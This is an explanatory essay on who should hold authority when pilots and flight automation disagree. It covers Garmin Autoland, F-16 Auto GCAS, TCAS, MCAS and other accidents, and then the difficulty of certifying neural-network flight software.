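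Headlines have called Autoland AI, and OECD's *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025) classifies it as an AI system because it controls an aircraft autonomously. But Autoland has no AI level on EASA's scale. Its record is evidence that carefully written rules can land a small aircraft, but it provides very little evidence about whether a neural network could.

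### The first emergency: King Air N479BR

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200, N479BR, left Aspen, Colorado, at around 1:43 p.m. The 1984 twin-engine turboprop had received Autoland in February 2025. Its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, was moving it to another airport with two pilots and no passengers on board.

The cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through about 23,000 feet. The air at that height is too thin to keep a pilot alert for more than a few minutes, and both pilots immediately put on oxygen masks. The Emergency Descent Mode engaged automatically. On a King Air, this mode turns the aircraft 90 degrees to the left, reduces power and descends to 15,000 feet, which is above every mountain in the continental United States. Autoland then starts if the crew does nothing for one minute, according to King Air Magazine (2023).

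The pilots chose to leave the emergency system on and watch it, ready to take over if it malfunctioned. Thurber, in *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*, quotes the operator's explanation that the aircraft was in cloud, among mountains and in icing conditions, and that nobody knew why the pressure had failed. The pilots also couldn't keep some of the system's functions and cancel others.

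Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. It sent controllers a synthetic voice message that the pilot was incapacitated and that the aircraft was two miles south of the airport and would land on runway 30 Right in 19 minutes. The flight track shows a wide circle to the southeast, presumably to lose height before the approach.

The pilots couldn't easily correct the message. A pilot flying nearby heard a crew member on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through a mask, report the loss of pressure. Max Trescott, a pilot and podcaster who was also in the air, recorded one of the King Air's pilots explaining that they could transmit only on that frequency unless they canceled Autoland. The tower controller treated the aircraft as having no radio, cleared it to land on any runway, and closed the airport to other traffic. It landed safely at about 2:20 p.m.,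 and a crew flew it home to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet.

The first news reports repeated an incorrect statement from Autoland's synthetic-voice broadcast that the pilot was incapacitated. The system has no other explanation to broadcast, even when the crew is conscious but wants help. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) now has an editor's note correcting the error, and Flightradar24 rewrote its post, *Garmin Emergency Autoland deployed for the first time*, after the operator's statement. The OECD monitor's entry still lists a headline with the mistake.

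### Was it right to leave the system on?

Garmin and the regulators certified Autoland on the assumption that the pilots would be unable to fly the aircraft, so they accepted lower reliability than airliners need for automatic landings in fog. Those landings require two or three of each critical component and suitable equipment at the airport. Straub wouldn't tell The Air Current which requirements Garmin and the regulators had relaxed.

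Some invented figures show why the assumption matters. Suppose Autoland lands safely 99 times in 100. If the pilot is unconscious and everyone would otherwise die, the system saves 99 of every 100 flights. But if a healthy crew would fail to land safely in only one of 10,000 emergencies, leaving Autoland on makes an accident 100 times as likely as letting the crew land.

The King Air's crew were between those cases. They were conscious, but a faulty mask could have changed that, and people short of oxygen often don't notice their judgement failing. Keeping the system on at high altitude was therefore a sensible precaution. The argument for it weakened as the aircraft descended into thicker air, though the pilots still had to deal with the cloud and ice.

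The rules on when pilots may use Autoland should be clearer. The King Air's flight manual supplement limits it to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, but the FAA told The Air Current that partially incapacitated pilots may use it too. The operator relied on a broader rule that lets the pilot in command depart from any regulation as far as an emergency requires. The supplement also doesn't mention that Autoland never abandons a landing, which a crew supervising it would need to know.

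A reader commenting on Ryan's article, *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, makes a different criticism, that the system flew the King Air east over high mountains at 18,000 feet for ten minutes when lower ground to the west would have allowed a faster descent. Nobody has publicly verified this, but it raises a good question for investigators, because an airport with a long runway and good weather may not be the best choice for people who urgently need to reach thicker air.

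The FAA said in December that it was investigating, and the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, was deciding whether to investigate. Neither appears to have published a report by mid-October 2026, so most of what is known about the crew's reasoning comes from their employer. Garmin told AIN that the system had performed as expected and that the company was learning from the event (*Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market*, 2026).

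*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) still counted only one recorded activation in a real emergency. One success is weak evidence of reliability, since a system that worked only half the time would have a 50% chance of the same result. The hundreds of test landings are better evidence that Autoland can land an aircraft, but they don't show how often a real emergency would involve something the engineers hadn't planned for.

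### How an F-16 avoids the ground

Hard turns drain blood from a fighter pilot's brain, and a pilot who passes out in one can leave the aircraft in a steep dive, seconds from the ground. Other pilots fly into the ground while conscious because they are disoriented or concentrating on a target. To prevent such crashes, the US Air Force began putting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) into service on F-16s in 2014, after decades of research with NASA and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

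Auto GCAS repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up at about five times the force of gravity. It compares this escape path with a stored map of the terrain, and flies the manoeuvre only when the margin between the path and the ground is about to disappear. Low altitude alone doesn't trigger it, because F-16s often fly low on purpose.

A simplified formula gives the height an aircraft loses while pulling out of a dive:

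*height lost ≈ V²(1 − cos γ) ÷ (g(n − 1))*

Here *V* is the speed, *γ* the angle of the dive, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, and *n* the force of the pull as a multiple of gravity. At 250 metres per second (about 490 knots) in a 45-degree dive, an aircraft pulling up with *n* = 5 loses about 1,500 feet during the pull. Before the pull begins, it loses about 580 feet every second, so spending two seconds rolling upright first adds nearly 1,200 feet. The real system also has to allow for errors in the map and in the aircraft's measured position.

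Starting the pull-up five seconds early would be safer in a single dive, but it would happen 2,900 feet higher and interrupt ordinary attack runs. Pilots would switch off a system that kept taking control unnecessarily. The engineers therefore tried to make it wait until after an alert pilot would have pulled up, so that a pilot who knows where the ground is would almost never notice it.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding a collision third. Collision avoidance comes last because an unnecessary pull-up could injure the pilot or cause a collision with another aircraft. Unlike Autoland, Auto GCAS usually acts too late for anyone to discuss whether it is right, but the pilot can cancel a recovery by holding a paddle switch on the control stick.

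In 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor, in another aircraft, shouted at him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness and flew on. The Air Force later released the video from his cockpit display.

The Air Force and Lockheed Martin credit Auto GCAS with saving more than ten F-16s and their pilots. Both organisations developed the system, and each save they count depends on a judgement about what would have happened without it. That judgement is easy when the pilot was unconscious in a dive, but harder when he was awake and might have pulled up a moment later. Even so, Auto GCAS has a much stronger record in real emergencies than Autoland.

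### Automatic descent on airliners

An airliner at 35,000 feet that loses cabin pressure has to descend quickly, because a pilot without oxygen may be able to think clearly for only 30 to 60 seconds. The crew normally puts on masks and starts the descent. On the Airbus A350, an automatic system can start the descent if the crew doesn't respond to the warning. The target altitude is about 10,000 feet, where people can breathe without masks, or higher if there are mountains below.

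The loss of Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005 shows what an automatic descent function is for. The cabin of the Boeing 737 failed to pressurise during the climb, and the pilots lost consciousness. The autopilot flew the aircraft to Athens and circled until the fuel ran out, and all 121 people on board died. An automatic descent soon after the first warning might have let the pilots recover, but a descent alone couldn't have landed the aircraft if they had remained unconscious.

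Garmin's Emergency Descent Mode on the King Air leads into Autoland because a small aircraft may have only one pilot. The main difference in an airliner is that its automatic descent is designed on the assumption that at least one of two pilots will be able to take over. Airlines that want to fly with smaller crews would have to replace that assumption.

| | Garmin Autoland | F-16 Auto GCAS | Airliner emergency descent |
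|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Button, loss of cabin pressure, erratic flying or an inactive pilot | The predicted escape path comes too close to the ground | Loss of cabin pressure and no response from the crew |
| **Time available** | Up to 10 seconds to cancel after a button press and about two minutes after an automatic activation; the flight to the airport may take many minutes | A second or two | Under a minute of clear thinking at 35,000 feet without oxygen |
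| **Who can cancel** | A pilot, or anyone who presses the disconnect button | The pilot, by holding a switch on the stick | Either pilot |
| **What happens afterwards** | The aircraft lands, stops on the runway and usually shuts down its engines | The pilot gets control back and flies on | The aircraft levels off, and the crew must choose an airport and land |

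## Who should have the last word when pilot and machine disagree?

Autoland and the F-16's ground collision avoidance both take control from a pilot, and both give it back if someone uses the right switch. This is one of four ways to divide authority between pilot and machine. The four differ in what happens when the pilot does nothing and when the pilot objects.

| Allocation of authority | If the pilot does nothing | If the pilot objects | Example |
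|---|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | Nothing happens | Nothing happens | A language model that suggests where to divert |
| It acts unless vetoed | It takes over when a countdown ends | It never starts | Autoland's automatic activation |
| It acts and can be cancelled | It carries on | It stops | The F-16's ground collision avoidance |
| It acts and cannot be cancelled | It carries on | It carries on | A hypothetical autopilot that won't let a pilot dive into a mountain |

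One system can use different rules at different moments, as Autoland does before and after its countdown ends.

Airline accidents provide evidence both for and against giving pilots the last word. People have died because a crew couldn't stop an automatic system that was wrong, and others have died because nobody on board could stop a pilot who meant to crash.

### A copilot that only gives advice

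*LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford University prototype that gives the pilot of a simulated Airbus A320neo advice from a language model. The system normally waits in an "armed" state until a warning from the aircraft or a question from the pilot activates it. It then collects the flight data, the aircraft's fault messages, and the weather and runways at nearby airports. It retrieves the ten most relevant passages from the manuals and sends everything to GPT-4o, with an instruction to answer briefly. The pilot can type follow-up questions.

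Three professional pilots tried the assistant in two emergencies. In the first, the fuel in the left and right wings became unbalanced during a flight from Miami to San Francisco. The assistant identified a possible leak and ranked the airports where the pilot could land. In the second, two hydraulic pumps failed on the final approach to Seattle in bad weather. The assistant advised the pilot to continue the landing because more systems might fail if the flight went on.

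All three pilots liked the help with choosing an airport. They wanted to speak to the assistant instead of typing, and they wanted it to know about runway directions and official notices to pilots. Its lack of this information could be dangerous, since the notices include runway closures. Pilots who followed the advice resolved the problem faster than those who didn't. But a faster decision is only better if the advice is right, and Schlichting and colleagues caution that speed isn't necessarily a measure of success.

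A larger test used a real aircraft, a Learjet 25. According to Stanford Report's *Stanford researchers, Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (2026), 24 pilots at the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew it through two specially written scenarios, once with an AI assistant on an iPad and once without. The researchers wanted to measure how the assistant affected the pilots' workload, decisions and diagnosis of confusing failures. In January 2026 they were still analysing the results, and had already built a version that can talk and process images.

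Comparing each pilot's flights with and without the assistant is a good design because it removes differences in skill between groups. It works only if the researchers balanced the order and the scenarios. If everyone had the assistant on the second flight, practice could look like a benefit of the software. Test pilots may also be better than most pilots at doubting their equipment. The most useful result for deciding who should have authority would be how often the pilots followed wrong advice.

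Limiting the machine to giving advice is probably the safest arrangement for a fuel leak in the cruise, because the pilot has time to check the manual. But on the approach to Seattle, the pilot has only seconds to decide whether to continue or climb away. He can't verify the advice in that time, so the language model may in practice make the decision. In *AeroCopilotBench*, the best model failed more than a quarter of its emergency runs, although it had no handbook to consult. A system that can only advise also can't help a pilot who has passed out.

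### Conflicting orders above Lake Constance

The collision-avoidance system TCAS also only advises, because the pilots usually have to fly the manoeuvre, but the rules can still give its advice priority over anyone else's. On 1 July 2002, two crews followed different rules.

A Tupolev Tu-154M carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were both at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigator, the BFU, reconstructs the last 50 seconds before the collision.

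| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller orders a quick descent to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | TCAS calls "climb", just as the crew begins to descend | TCAS calls "descend", and the pilot does so |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS calls for a faster descent |
| 13 | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio |
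| 8 | TCAS calls for a faster climb, but the crew keeps descending | |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died in the collision. A co-pilot in the Tupolev pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, but the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The wording of their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The BFU found that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory.

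The controller had less information than either TCAS unit. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled his visual conflict warning and his main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to call him but couldn't get through. The Zurich controller told the Tupolev crew to look for the Boeing on their right, when it was on their left. He didn't hear the Boeing crew's report, and TCAS could not automatically send him its instructions.

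Another advantage of TCAS is that the two units coordinate, so if one calls for a climb, the other calls for a descent. A pilot who does the opposite of what TCAS advises is likely to fly towards the other aircraft. The controller's plan might also have worked if both crews had followed it, because the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,000 feet below. The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS while the other followed the controller.

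The BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller orders the opposite, unless doing so would be too dangerous. This gives the machine priority over the controller and lets the pilot refuse it only in limited cases. That is the right rule for a conflict that lasts 36 seconds, provided every crew knows it beforehand.

### The 737 MAX and an override that lasted five seconds

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), rule-based software that lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS became active when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and an angle-of-attack sensor gave too high a reading, according to *Assumptions Used in the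 Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the NTSB, the US accident investigator.

Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS's nose-down movement at any time with switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor reading was still high, MCAS lowered the nose again five seconds after they released the switches.

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds, and the crew trimmed it back up. MCAS stopped activating when they later extended the flaps. They retracted the flaps almost two minutes later, and MCAS activated more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few activations. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

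A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They noticed the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, and the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. The problem returned when he reconnected the motor, so he disconnected it again. The crew finished the flight using manual trim. They didn't know what MCAS was. Boeing hadn't told airlines or pilots about it, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019).

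That flight is the best evidence for the view that a good crew could have coped. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the Indonesian investigators found weaknesses in the accident crew's flying, use of checklists and communication, which had already appeared in training. But an override will fail with some crews if they have to guess the right procedure for a system they don't know about. The second accident also shows that finding the switches wasn't always enough.

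On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 suddenly read 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees more than the right one. After the second MCAS command, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. The stabiliser was still in a nose-down position, so they had to keep pulling hard on the controls. The switches also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, the easiest way to correct the stabiliser's position. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs by the pilots, so they had probably turned the trim motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the investigation concluded that recovery wasn't possible without a suitable procedure or training.

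Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted MCAS command, act immediately and follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing's assessment followed official guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds. On that basis, Boeing classified the failure as "major", the middle of five severity classes.

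Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it left out the other effects of a false sensor reading, so its test pilots had only one problem to recognise. On the accident flights, the control column also shook to warn of a stall, and alerts indicated that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. None of these warnings identified the real cause. An alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors existed, but Boeing hadn't enabled it correctly, according to GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash*.

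Boeing's assumption that pilots would override the system made the rest of the design less safe. Boeing expected them to correct a failure quickly, so it rated the failure as less severe, which made a single sensor acceptable. A manufacturer that uses human override to justify a lower severity rating needs much better evidence that the override works than a test that omitted most of the alarms.

The FAA (2022) lists reliance on a single sensor, repeated commands and the amount of stabiliser movement among the safety issues with MCAS. Boeing changed all three. MCAS now needs both sensors to agree and activates only once in response to a false reading, and the pilot can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.

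### Qantas 72 and a command nobody could stop

Adding sensors isn't a complete solution. The Airbus A330 that flew as Qantas Flight 72 on 7 October 2008 had three units supplying angle-of-attack data to its flight-control computers. While the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet, one unit began sending brief false values, and the computers responded by lowering the nose.

The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), from Australia's transport accident investigator, explains how the false data got through. The computers compared all three values and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed too much from the others, the computers used a stored value instead for 1.2 seconds. This method handled almost every fault but failed when a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first.

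The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds. It threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling, and at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed about 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

Airbus redesigned the software after the accident. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. It classified the effect as hazardous and found that the rate met the safety target for hazardous failures, even though dozens of people needed hospital treatment after the accident.

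The ATSB judged the crew's response timely and appropriate, but no pilot could have diagnosed and cancelled the first command in under two seconds. A cancel button would not help with a command that short, so designers have to treat the system as if nobody could overrule it. The crew's authority mattered afterwards, when they had to decide whether to continue to Perth with a system that might issue the same command again.

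### Germanwings 9525 and a pilot who meant harm

The 737 MAX and Qantas 72 suggest giving the pilot more power to overrule the machine, but Germanwings Flight 9525 suggests giving the pilot less. On 24 March 2015, the captain of the Airbus A320 left the cockpit during the cruise from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016) reports that half a minute after the door closed, the co-pilot changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest setting available. He had practised similar settings on the previous flight.

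The aircraft descended on autopilot for ten minutes. The co-pilot didn't answer the controllers and kept the door locked while people outside called, knocked and finally hit it hard. The ground warning system sounded 25 seconds before impact, but it could only warn. All 150 people on board died.

Every automatic system worked as designed, and so did the cockpit door. Airlines had reinforced their cockpit doors against attackers after 11 September 2001, and in this case the door locked out the captain. The BEA considered alternatives such as fingerprint access, a key that a pilot could take when leaving, and moving the lavatory inside the secure area. It recommended none of them, because each one weakened security or cost more for little benefit, and because it considered an attack from the cabin the greater threat.

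After the accident, EASA recommended keeping at least two people in the cockpit. This makes suicide harder, and a flight attendant could open the door for the captain. But a second person can't always win a struggle for the controls. The BEA lists a 1994 Royal Air Maroc flight on which the captain deliberately flew into the ground with the co-pilot beside him. On a Japan Airlines flight in 1982, the co-pilot tried to pull up while the captain pushed the controls forward with both hands.

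### How often would a takeover be justified?

A system that acts on its own will sometimes take control from a healthy pilot. How often depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the chance that the pilot becomes incapacitated in a given hour, *s* the chance that the system detects it, and *f* the chance that the system activates during an hour in which the pilot is fine. When the system activates, the chance that the pilot really is incapacitated is:

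*P(incapacitated | activation) = sp ÷ (sp + f(1 − p))*

The fraction is the number of correct activations divided by the number of all activations. The BEA describes a medical guideline, the "1% rule", that gives a realistic value for *p*. Under this rule, some European countries let a pilot fly in a two-pilot crew if the pilot's yearly risk of incapacitation is no more than 1%. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is about one in a million (10⁻⁶) per hour. Because 1% is the upper limit, the average pilot's risk is probably lower.

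Now take a billion flight hours and suppose that *s* is 0.95. About 1,000 pilots become incapacitated and the system detects 950 of them. If *f* is 10⁻⁵, it also activates about 10,000 times with a healthy pilot:

*950 ÷ (950 + 10,000) ≈ 9%*

If *f* is 10⁻⁷, there are only about 100 false activations:

*950 ÷ (950 + 100) ≈ 90%*

Even if the system detected every incapacitated pilot, the figure would still round to 9%, because incapacitation is so rare that the result depends mainly on the number of false activations.

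A system that is wrong nine times in ten may still be worth having if a missed emergency is much worse than a false alarm. Let *M* be the harm from leaving an incapacitated pilot in control and *F* the harm from taking control from a healthy one. If a takeover would prevent all of *M*, it does less harm on average than doing nothing when:

*M ÷ F > f(1 − p) ÷ (sp)*

The right-hand side is about 10.5 when *f* is 10⁻⁵ and about 0.105 when *f* is 10⁻⁷. Invented values for the harm show how the best rule changes. Losing the aircraft counts as 1,000. A false takeover that the pilot can cancel counts as 2, for fright and disruption. A false takeover that the pilot can't cancel counts as 200, assuming that one in five would end in a crash because the false data that triggered the system could also cause it to make errors in flight. With two pilots, suppose the second fails to take over from the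 first once in 100 times, which reduces *M* to 10.

| Crew | Can a pilot cancel? | M ÷ F | Take over if f = 10⁻⁵? | Take over if f = 10⁻⁷? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pilot | Yes | 500 | Yes | Yes |
| One pilot | No | 5 | No | Yes |
| Two pilots | Yes | 5 | No | Yes |
| Two pilots | No | 0.05 | No | No |

Even the poor detector is worth having when there is one pilot with a working cancel button, but even the good one does more harm than benefit when there are two healthy pilots and no way to cancel.

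The same reasoning helps designers decide how sensitive to make the system. Suppose a more sensitive setting raises *s* from 0.95 to 0.99 but also raises *f* from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵. In a billion hours with one pilot on board, it catches 40 more emergencies, which prevents 40,000 units of harm, but adds 9,900 false takeovers. The change is worthwhile if the pilot can cancel these takeovers, since they then cause 19,800 units of harm, but not if the pilot can't, since they then cause nearly two million. A good cancel button therefore lets designers use a more sensitive setting and catch more real emergencies.

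The chance that the pilot is unfit, *p*, also depends on the circumstances. If the cabin has just lost pressure, it might be one in ten instead of one in a million. But healthy pilots who are busy with oxygen masks may look inactive to the system. If one in five of them did, an activation would be correct only about 35% of the time. The system took over the King Air N479BR after a loss of cabin pressure, while its crew was conscious.

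### What a pilot needs to overrule a machine

The calculation assumes that a pilot who can cancel will do so in time. To do that, the pilot needs not only a switch but also to know that the system is acting and that it is wrong. American rules require alerts that let the crew identify the problem and decide what to do, even when several sound at once. The Lion Air crew felt the nose go down, but the alerts directed their attention to speed and altitude. A message such as "automatic nose-down trim: left sensor disagrees" would have been more useful than another alarm.

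The pilot also needs enough time to notice the problem, work out the cause and act. Manufacturers should measure how long this takes ordinary airline crews who don't expect the failure, with every related alarm sounding, and design for the slower crews rather than the average. If the slower crews need 20 seconds and the aircraft becomes unrecoverable in 15, the manufacturer can't count the pilot as a safeguard.

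To work, an override has to stop the unwanted action and keep it stopped. The American rule on such automatic systems requires only that the pilot can make an "initial counteraction" without exceptional skill or strength. The 737 MAX's trim switches let pilots do that repeatedly, but did not stop MCAS for good. The cutout switches did, but they also disabled the electric trim. A better control would disable the faulty function and leave the pilot everything else. In the most extreme case, the Germanwings captain probably knew that something was badly wrong at least five minutes before the crash, but he could not reach any control.

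Finally, the pilot has to know what will happen after the system disengages. When the autopilot disconnected on Air France 447, the crew had to fly with unreliable speed readings and without the usual stall protection. The Ethiopian crew had to take over an aircraft that was pulling hard towards the ground. They would have had much less force to fight if they had restored the trim with the electric switches before cutting out the motor, but they needed to be taught that order. When a pilot cancels any automated takeover, the system should give a short message stating the aircraft's current condition and which functions no longer work.

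### Should any takeover be impossible to cancel?

The case for a system that the pilot cannot cancel rests on flights like Germanwings 9525, because a pilot who plans to crash would cancel any system he could. If the A320 had been able to block the descent, climb to a safe height and land by itself, the 149 other people on board might have lived. The same system could protect against a hijacker at the controls, or a pilot so disoriented that he fights a correct recovery until the plane crashes.

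One objection is that software can't easily recognise intent. The Germanwings co-pilot was conscious and used the controls normally, so an incapacitation detector wouldn't have found anything wrong. A system could look for a combination of signs, such as an unexplained descent, unanswered radio calls and a locked door, but a crew dealing with a loss of cabin pressure also descends quickly and may not answer the radio for a while.

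Deliberate crashes are also much rarer than heart attacks and fainting. Suppose a pilot tries to crash once in 100 million flight hours, so *p* is 10⁻⁸. With the good detector from before, only 9% of takeovers would be correct. Raising this to 90% again would require a false activation rate of one in a billion hours, the limit regulators set for a catastrophic failure. The fault behind Qantas 72 affected an aircraft's flight path only once in 28 million hours, so a fleet could fly for many years before anyone discovered that such a system was less reliable than its makers believed.

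Cyber risk further weakens the case for a system that pilots can't switch off. If an attacker interferes with the system, pilots who can switch it off are a last line of defence; without that option, anyone who gains control of the system controls the aircraft. Letting people on the ground start or stop the takeover would add a communication link to protect and more staff who might misuse their access. An attacker could also lead the system to the wrong place by feeding it false position data, without breaking into its software. Since a whole fleet usually runs the same software, one weakness could affect many aircraft on the same day.

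The reinforced cockpit door is the closest real example. Regulators introduced it to keep out one threat and made it very hard to get through, and it then kept out the people who could have stopped a different threat inside the cockpit. An autopilot that nobody can overrule could fail in the same way, for example by preventing a healthy crew from intervening when they can see that the plane is about to land on an occupied runway.

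A narrower measure would avoid most of these problems. The autopilot could reject a target altitude below the terrain ahead unless the aircraft is on an approach to an airport. The pilots could still disconnect it and fly by hand, so a map error wouldn't prevent them from descending. A pilot determined to crash could also disconnect it, and the Royal Air Maroc captain disengaged his autopilot before he crashed. The limit would remove only the easiest method, but a pilot who has to push the aircraft down by hand must keep acting for minutes, which gives the pilot more chances to hesitate and a colleague more chances to intervene.

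When a pilot may be incapacitated, the best rule on this evidence is for the automation to give a clear warning, wait as long as the danger allows before taking over, and stay off once a pilot cancels it. TCAS should keep its priority over controllers because it has fresher information and coordinates both aircraft. The case for a takeover that no one can cancel isn't strong enough yet, because it would prevent a very rare kind of crash and nobody has shown that it wouldn't cause more crashes of another kind.

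## How could a learned flight system be shown to be safe?

If Garmin Autoland loses its GPS signal, it flies straight ahead until the signal returns. A camera that recognised runways could help it land without GPS. Nobody can write rules that describe every runway in every light, so the camera's software would almost certainly be a neural network. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, aviation is turning to machine learning for tasks that conventional engineering can't readily do or does less efficiently, such as seeing in poor visibility.

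The aircraft would then depend on a learned component with nobody on board fit to take over. A regulator would want strong evidence that the component rarely fails, and the usual method of certifying software can't provide it.

### Why ordinary software certification fits badly

Engineers normally develop airborne software under DO-178C, an industry standard that the FAA and EASA accept. They start with a written requirement, for example that the autopilot must hold the selected altitude to within 100 feet. They break this into more detailed requirements, write code for each one, and test the code against them. They keep records that link every requirement to its code and all the code back to a requirement. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes this traceability as part of the foundation of software certification. Engineers have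 to justify or remove any code that they can't trace to a requirement, because it might do something nobody intended.

They must also show that their tests exercised the whole program. At design assurance level C, the tests have to run every statement in the code. At level A, the strictest, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change that decision's outcome by itself.

A runway detector can have a written requirement too, such as locating the runway's edges to within five metres. The code that runs the network is easy to trace, since it mostly multiplies and adds, but the weights that determine its behaviour are not. A presentation on a planned standard for machine learning, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), identifies this as the gap in current certification. People can't directly understand the design that training produces or trace its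 details to what the aircraft needs.

Coverage tests also lose most of their value, because a test with a single photograph can run nearly every line of the network's code, even if the network is untrained and its weights are random.

A learned system is also harder to correct than ordinary code. A programmer can usually fix a bug by changing a few lines and can work out what else the change affects. If a neural network fails to detect a runway, engineers usually retrain it, which can change every weight, and the new version may fail on images that the old one handled.

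Even when a system follows written rules, tracing its behavior to a specification doesn't show that the specification is safe. MCAS on the 737 MAX did what Boeing had specified, but the specification was flawed. A reviewer could at least have read it and asked why the system relied on one sensor, whereas a trained network has no specification that detailed to review.

### How many hours of testing would be enough?

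An alternative is to judge the network only by what it does. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, a specialist named Ford argues that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and effect on safety, whatever technology is inside. This can work when a system only has to be fairly reliable, but not at the level of reliability airliners need.

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour. The chance that it completes *n* hours of testing without failing is:

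*P(no failures) = e^(−λn)*

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect test, set this chance to 5% and solve for *λ*:

*λ = ln(20) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n*

This is the 95% upper bound. A system that has run for 3,000 hours without a failure could still plausibly fail once in every 1,000 hours. The same formula gives the testing needed to support each of the usual limits for large aeroplanes. The last column assumes 100 test aircraft that each fly 1,000 hours a year.

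| Severity of the failure | Usual limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 3 years |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 300 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 30,000 years |

One failure during the test would raise the bound to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, and any change to the software would, strictly speaking, restart the count. Experience in service would not be enough either. If 1,000 airliners each flew 60,000 hours without a failure, the combined 60 million hours would lower the bound only to 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 50 times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

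A failure-free record is also weaker evidence of future safety than it looks. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible before the test, then after *n* failure-free hours the chance of another *t* hours without a failure is *n ÷ (n + t)*. After those 60 million hours, there would be a 50% chance of at least one failure in the next 60 million.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method could establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. Direct testing takes far too long. Reliability growth models, which predict the final failure rate from how it falls during debugging, also need too much testing.

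The remaining option was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions check one another. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is well within the limit of once in a billion. But if 1% of each version's failures have a cause that affects both, they will fail together about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times too often. Butler and Finelli pointed out that no experiment can justify assuming independence at this level. Developers would have to show that joint failures occur less than once in a billion hours, which takes as much testing as before.

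The paper predates modern neural networks, but its objection probably applies even more strongly to them. Two networks trained on the same photographs will not have been trained on anything those photographs left out.

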